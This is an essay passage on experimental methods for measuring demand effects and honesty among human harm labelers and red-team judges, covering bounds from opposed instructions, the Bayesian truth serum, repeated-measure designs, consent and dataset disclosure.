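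The 0.13 SD gap is between the groups told "more" and "fewer". If each sentence moves people by half that amount, comparing either group with the neutral group requires the 1,240 labelers in the last row. The company would need the same number to detect whether the safety message changes the gap between the "more" and "fewer" groups by 0.13 SD. The main effect of the safety message is easier to detect, because half of all labelers read it. With 465 people who read the message and 465 who didn't, the study could detect an effect of about 0.11 SD.

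These numbers apply when labelers work alone. In an office where people discuss the task, the company should give everyone on a team the same set of instructions. With teams of 10 and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates' average ratings, it would need 45 percent more labelers, or about 450 for each sentence.

### What the bounds mean

Suppose labelers flag 27 percent of the answers when given the "fewer" sentence, 30 percent when given neither sentence, and 34 percent when given the "more" sentence. If the method's assumptions hold, the share they would flag if they had no wish to please is between 27 and 34 percent. With 310 labelers per group, sampling error adds up to about 3 points at each end, so a cautious report would give 24 to 37 percent.

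When the company compares two chatbots, it should allow for demand affecting them differently. If the bounds are 18 to 22 percent for A and 27 to 34 percent for B, the true difference could be from 5 to 16 points. B looks more harmful throughout that range, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the difference.

The bounds are invalid if people, on average, move away from what the sentence asks for. That seems unlikely, since only about one person in 20 defied the request for a favor in de Quidt and colleagues' study. But labelers with strong views about chatbots that refuse too much might defy it more often. If the group asked to flag fewer clearly flags more than the neutral group, the company shouldn't calculate bounds.

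They also fail if other hints in the task, such as months of feedback about missed harms, outweigh the added sentence, so a narrow gap among experienced labelers doesn't rule out demand effects. Testing newcomers separately and adding two groups with the stronger favor wording would help. About 130 labelers in each group would be enough to detect the 0.2 SD gap that Winichakul and colleagues found.

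A third failure occurs if the sentence changes what labelers think "harmful" means. The company can check this by asking labelers afterwards which kinds of content the word covers. If the groups give different definitions, the gap between their labels is partly due to their different understandings of the word.

Even valid bounds do not measure social desirability. A labeler who flags answers to feel responsible may do so in all three groups, which would leave the differences between the groups unchanged. To measure that pressure, the company would have to vary who can see the labels.

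### Changing the purpose, the audience and the judge

A neutral purpose statement is easy to adopt, but nobody has shown that it makes harm labels more accurate. Its main side effect may be that labelers put in less effort. In Chandler and Kapelner's experiment with medical images, people did more work when they knew it would help medical researchers. If the protocol shows that the safety message doesn't affect ratings, the company can keep it to motivate labelers. If the message raises the share of items flagged, the cause could be demand or a lower threshold for flagging. Labelers' harm ratings can help distinguish the two, because a lower threshold would produce more flags without higher harm ratings.

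Evidence from other settings gives better support for keeping labelers' identities from the requester. People admit more on a web form than to an interviewer, and in Almog's study, freelancers labeled images more accurately when the evaluator couldn't see how often they had followed the AI. A contractor could hold the names and account codes and pass on only the labels. The contractor would then have to do the quality control, and labelers might guess what it wants instead, since it decides who gets more work. A promise of confidentiality helps only if labelers believe it, and it can't stop them from wanting to look good to themselves.

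Red-team projects can have someone other than the attacker judge whether each attack succeeded. In Anthropic's data, raters agreed slightly more about which attacks had succeeded when the attackers' own ratings were left out, which supports using independent judges. The main drawback is the reading time. If it takes five minutes to judge a conversation, two judges for each of STAR's 8,360 conversations would need about 1,400 hours in total. Independent judging also exposes more people to disturbing material. Judges may miss what an attacker was trying to do, so attackers could write a short note explaining their aim, which judges would read after giving a first rating.

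### Asking what others would say

A labeler who doesn't want to call an answer harmless may be willing to say that others would. But such a prediction mixes the labeler's own opinion with their beliefs about other people. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) describes a classic experiment in which students said whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Those who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be. This may be a bias, or it may be a sensible inference, since each student's own opinion was the only one they knew for certain.

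Predictions are therefore a poor substitute for labels, but they can reveal a mistaken belief about the norm. If 40 percent of labelers flag an answer, but labelers predict on average that 60 percent will, they overestimate how strict their colleagues are. A company could then drop any bonus for agreeing with the majority, since the bonus would push labelers toward a standard that most of them don't hold. Asking for predictions as well as labels roughly doubles the number of responses per item.

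### Paying for surprisingly common answers

In 2004, the economist and psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed using such predictions to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. His method is called the Bayesian truth serum. Everyone gives an answer and predicts what share of people will choose each option. The score for an answer is

information score = ln(actual share / geometric mean of predicted shares)

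Respondents also receive a score for their predictions:

prediction score = α × sum over options of [actual share × ln(own predicted share / actual share)]

The constant α sets how much predictions count. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other scores below zero.

Suppose 40 percent of labelers call an answer harmless and 60 percent call it harmful, while the geometric means of their predictions for those shares are 25 and 73 percent. Labelers who said "harmless" score ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and those who said "harmful" score ln(0.60/0.73), or −0.20. The minority answer scores higher because it was more common than predicted. A bonus for matching the majority would instead have gone to those who said "harmful". If α is 1, a labeler who predicted an even split would lose 0.02 for the prediction error.

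People have an incentive to be honest because they treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who finds an answer harmless might think that 45 percent of people agree, but expect those who disagree to guess only 20 percent. This person expects the average prediction to fall between the two figures, and so expects "harmless" to be more common than predicted. By the same reasoning, someone who finds the answer harmful expects "harmful" to be more common than predicted. Both do best, on average, by telling the truth, provided that others do too.

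Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that real surveys are unlikely to meet the theory's assumptions. The theory assumes that people start from a shared belief and update it with their own opinion, as a statistician would. It also needs enough respondents that no individual changes the result, but with five labelers per output, one label changes an answer's actual share by 20 percentage points. Later versions of the method can work in theory with as few as three people on a yes-or-no question. Honesty is also only one possible equilibrium of the game, meaning a pattern of answers in which nobody gains by changing only their own.

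Early tests were encouraging. Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognized, a third of which the researchers had invented. They paid $25 each to the highest-scoring third of the truth serum group and to a random third of the control group. People paid by score claimed to recognize fewer invented items and about as many real ones, even when the researchers also offered 10 cents for every item they said they recognized. They also took about a minute longer. In another experiment, the researchers paid participants by score without any explanation, and these participants also claimed to recognize fewer invented items as the survey went on.

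In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) asked 3,854 MTurk workers to flip a coin five times and paid them a cent for each head they reported. Honest workers would have reported tails half the time. Workers in the control group reported tails 43 percent of the time, while those told about the truth serum did so 47 percent of the time, which closed more than half of the gap to 50 percent.

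But the coin-flip workers never saw their scores. They had only read that MIT researchers had developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, and that the top third would earn a 50-cent bonus. In a similar experiment with dice, showing people their scores as they answered did not significantly improve honesty over the announcement alone. The threat of detection may therefore explain most of the improvement in honesty. The method would still be useful for catching lies, but labelers who believe an algorithm is checking their honesty may also choose answers they think will look honest.

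Results for opinions are mixed. Weaver and Prelec report that the truth serum removed a common bias from people's judgments about contributing to a public good. But in a registered report, *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen found no significant difference between answers collected with the truth serum and with ordinary payment. A journal reviews the plan for a registered report before the researchers collect data.

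*Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025), another registered report, asked 877 people on Prolific how much they agreed with ten statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups". The truth serum lowered agreement by 0.36 SD, although Neville and Williams had expected it to make people admit to more disreputable views. Paying part of the bonus halfway through, to show that the money was real, made no detectable difference.

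Neville and Williams suggest that participants may have tried harder to look good because they knew researchers would scrutinize their answers. Alternatively, the researchers may have misjudged which answers were desirable. For example, people may agree that younger workers are more productive because it is a common opinion they haven't thought much about, rather than one they are ashamed to admit. In that case, lower agreement could reflect more careful thought, but people in the truth serum groups did not consistently take longer to answer.

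Most of the successful tests involved facts, such as how a coin had landed or whether a name was familiar. Harm labels are closer to the opinions in the registered reports, so a safety project has little reason to adopt the truth serum without first testing it on its own task. Lehmann (2024), who reviewed such methods, names data labeling as a possible use but suggests simple, intuitive methods may be easier to test and apply.

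### Repeated and reworded items

A team can separate ordinary inconsistency from the effect of wording by repeating items within a task. A 24-item task, for example, could have 20 new items, two exact repeats and two reworded repeats. If labelers change their verdict on 15 percent of the exact repeats and 22 percent of the reworded ones, wording accounts for about 7 percentage points. The comparison that Ghafouri and colleagues made with PluriHarms lacked this baseline. The four extra items add a fifth to the cost of labeling. Like any consistency check, they can't detect a demand effect that shifts both answers the same way.

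Asking the same people twice also makes experiments more precise, because each person serves as their own comparison, but researchers disagree about how much it distorts the results. People who recognize a question may repeat their earlier answer to seem consistent, or work out what the study is about from what changed. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs in six studies and found that asking twice tended to give the same results as asking once, with much more precision. Many researchers have since cited the paper to justify asking twice.

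*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports a larger test with 13,163 people that ran each of six experiments in three samples. Repeated measures made the effects about 20 percent smaller (95 percent confidence interval 12 to 29 percent) but cut the standard error roughly in half. Placing the two questions further apart didn't reduce the distortion and may have increased it slightly.

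A plausible explanation is that people wanted to seem consistent. The effects shrank by more than half among people who correctly reported whether their answers had changed, and hardly at all among the others. Jordan and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, because the experiment affected who answered that question correctly. They still recommend repeated measures in most cases, although a revised version of their paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, recommends them in "many" cases.

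Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the size of the project:

typical error = √(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose a change in wording truly shifts harm ratings by 0.13 SD, and showing each labeler both wordings loses 20 percent of that effect, a bias of 0.026 SD. With 310 labelers per group and 20 ratings each, showing each labeler only one wording gives a standard error of 0.047 SD, which is also the typical error because this design doesn't have that bias. If showing both wordings halves the standard error, the typical error falls to 0.035 SD, even with the bias. With 3,100 labelers per group, the typical error is 0.015 SD for one wording and 0.027 SD for both. Showing each labeler one wording is more accurate above about 740 labelers per group.

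Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, identify a further condition for designs in which everyone sees both versions, half in each order. The first version may influence answers to the second, which they call carryover. If τ is the true effect and δ is the difference in average carryover between the two orders, pooling all the answers estimates

τ + δ/2

Pooling the answers from both orders gives an unbiased estimate even if the first wording affects responses to the second, as long as this carryover is equal on average in both orders. If an alarming wording leaves people alarmed when they read the mild one, but the mild wording has no lasting effect, the estimate will be biased however many labelers take part.

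Researchers often test for unequal carryover and pool the answers if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that this test usually has less statistical power than the test for the effect itself. One experiment by Clifford and colleagues, which used a three-point scale, could reliably detect an effect of 0.20 points, but could reliably detect a carryover difference only if it was at least 0.34 points. In a simulation based on that experiment, with a carryover difference of 0.19 points, the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect only 43 percent of the time.

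They recommend reporting how large the carryover difference would have to be to make a significant result disappear. As a multiple of the pooled estimate, this is

2 × (1 − 1.96/|t|)

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error. For t = 6, the difference would have to be 1.35 times the estimate. In eight papers that Liu and Zhang examined, the threshold averaged 1.17 and the observed difference averaged 0.35, so most of the published conclusions about the direction of an effect look safe. Estimates of its size are less so.

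A harm-labeling project can show each labeler both wordings in random order. The first answers can be analyzed as an ordinary experiment, and the second answers add precision if the team can justify assuming that the first wording affects the second answer equally in either order. Labelers may also drop out of the longer task. Diaz and Rossiter, in *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design*, warn that dropouts and higher costs can reduce the sample enough to offset some of the added precision.

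Demand treatments are poorly suited to repetition on the same person. A labeler who first reads that the company expects more flags and then that it expects fewer will realize that the company is testing compliance. In the dictator game, opposite requests for a favor moved people's answers 0.89 SD apart when each person had already answered once without a request, but 0.69 SD apart when separate groups answered only once. The samples differed, but this suggests that repetition can make people more compliant, even though it usually makes experimental effects smaller.

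### Hiding a purpose and asking for consent

Labelers are less likely to guess what a requester hopes for if they don't know why the project exists. But they need to know something about its purpose and content to decide whether to take part. Someone may refuse to train a commercial chatbot or read descriptions of child abuse, and they can't make that choice if the project is described only as "a study of language". Requesters should tell labelers in advance what material they may see, who will receive their labels, whether the labels may train an AI, and how their answers could affect pay or future work.

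Researchers can usually wait until the labeling is finished to reveal the hypothesis, the comparison between groups and which result they hope for. The consent form can say that instructions differ between participants and that the requester will explain why afterwards. That explanation should include both of the opposed sentences, and labelers should be able to withdraw their answers without losing pay. For labelers who will stay on the project, the explanation should also say that neither sentence was a rule. The company should leave the labels from the "more" and "fewer" groups out of its training data.

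This approach doesn't remove the effect of knowing that an AI will learn from the labels. Treiman and colleagues found that such knowledge changes behavior in a bargaining game, at least among people who read about it. The protocol above tells everyone about AI training in the same words and varies only the extra sentence about protecting the public, so it can't show how people would have labeled without knowing about the training. To find that out, a requester would have to hide a use of people's work that some of them might reject.

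The truth serum has a similar problem. Frank and colleagues kept the scoring formula from participants in case they exploited it. Secrecy is defensible for a small bonus in a short study, but it would be harder to justify if the formula decided whether labelers kept their jobs.

### Giving rules without giving hints

A company's labeling instructions should state the rules of its safety policy explicitly, because vague instructions make labelers guess, but they shouldn't reveal what result the company hopes for. For example, they could say "Mark an answer as harmful if it gives working instructions for making a poisonous gas." They should leave out "Remember that we want to catch as much harm as possible," which hints at the hoped-for result without telling labelers which additional answers to mark. If the company wants labelers to mark doubtful cases, it should write a rule for those cases.

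Worked examples need the same care. A set that includes a harmful answer, a harmless answer about a dangerous subject and a needless refusal would show the boundary better than a set in which the refusal is always preferred. Experts could check the labels against a set of answers that clearly follow or break the rule. Any difference in how the "more" and "fewer" groups label those answers reflects a mistake, so the protocol's results are easier to interpret for these answers than for opinions.

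If a company wants both policy labels and independent opinions, it is safer to ask separate groups, because the policy may shape the opinion of someone asked for both. Suppose one group finds that 20 percent of answers break the policy, while 35 percent of the other group's own verdicts are "harmful". The company can then decide whether to change its policy. If it had mixed both questions in one set of instructions, it might have recorded 28 percent without knowing what that number measured.

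### What to disclose

People who use a dataset or read a red-team report can't judge these effects unless they know how the requester obtained the answers. The publisher should include at least the following:

| Subject | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Full text, scales, worked examples, and the dates of any changes or messages to labelers |
| Purpose | Recruitment notice, consent form, and what people knew about the requester and AI training |
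| Audience | Who could link answers to a person, and who reviewed them |
| Pay and screening | Rates, bonuses, reasons for rejecting work, and how many people each check removed |
| Layout | Order of items, number per screen, and any AI suggestions shown |
| Answers | Individual labels with the version of the instructions and position in the task, not just the majority verdict |
| Checks | Results for repeated items, reworded questions and demand treatments, including those that found nothing |
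| Red-teaming | Who chose the subjects, which subjects people could avoid, the number of attempts and replies, and who judged success |

Publishing individual labels can reveal who the labelers are, especially if their nationality or religion is included. The publisher can replace account codes with random ones, group or remove personal details, and share sensitive records only with approved researchers. It should also withhold working instructions for serious attacks, but still report how many attacks there were and how it counted them.

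A project should report some of this information alongside its main result. In the example above, the company could report that labelers flagged 30 percent of answers under neutral instructions, 27 percent when told to expect fewer flags, and 34 percent when told to expect more. It should add that all the labelers knew the ratings might train an AI and that the company could trace each rating to an account.
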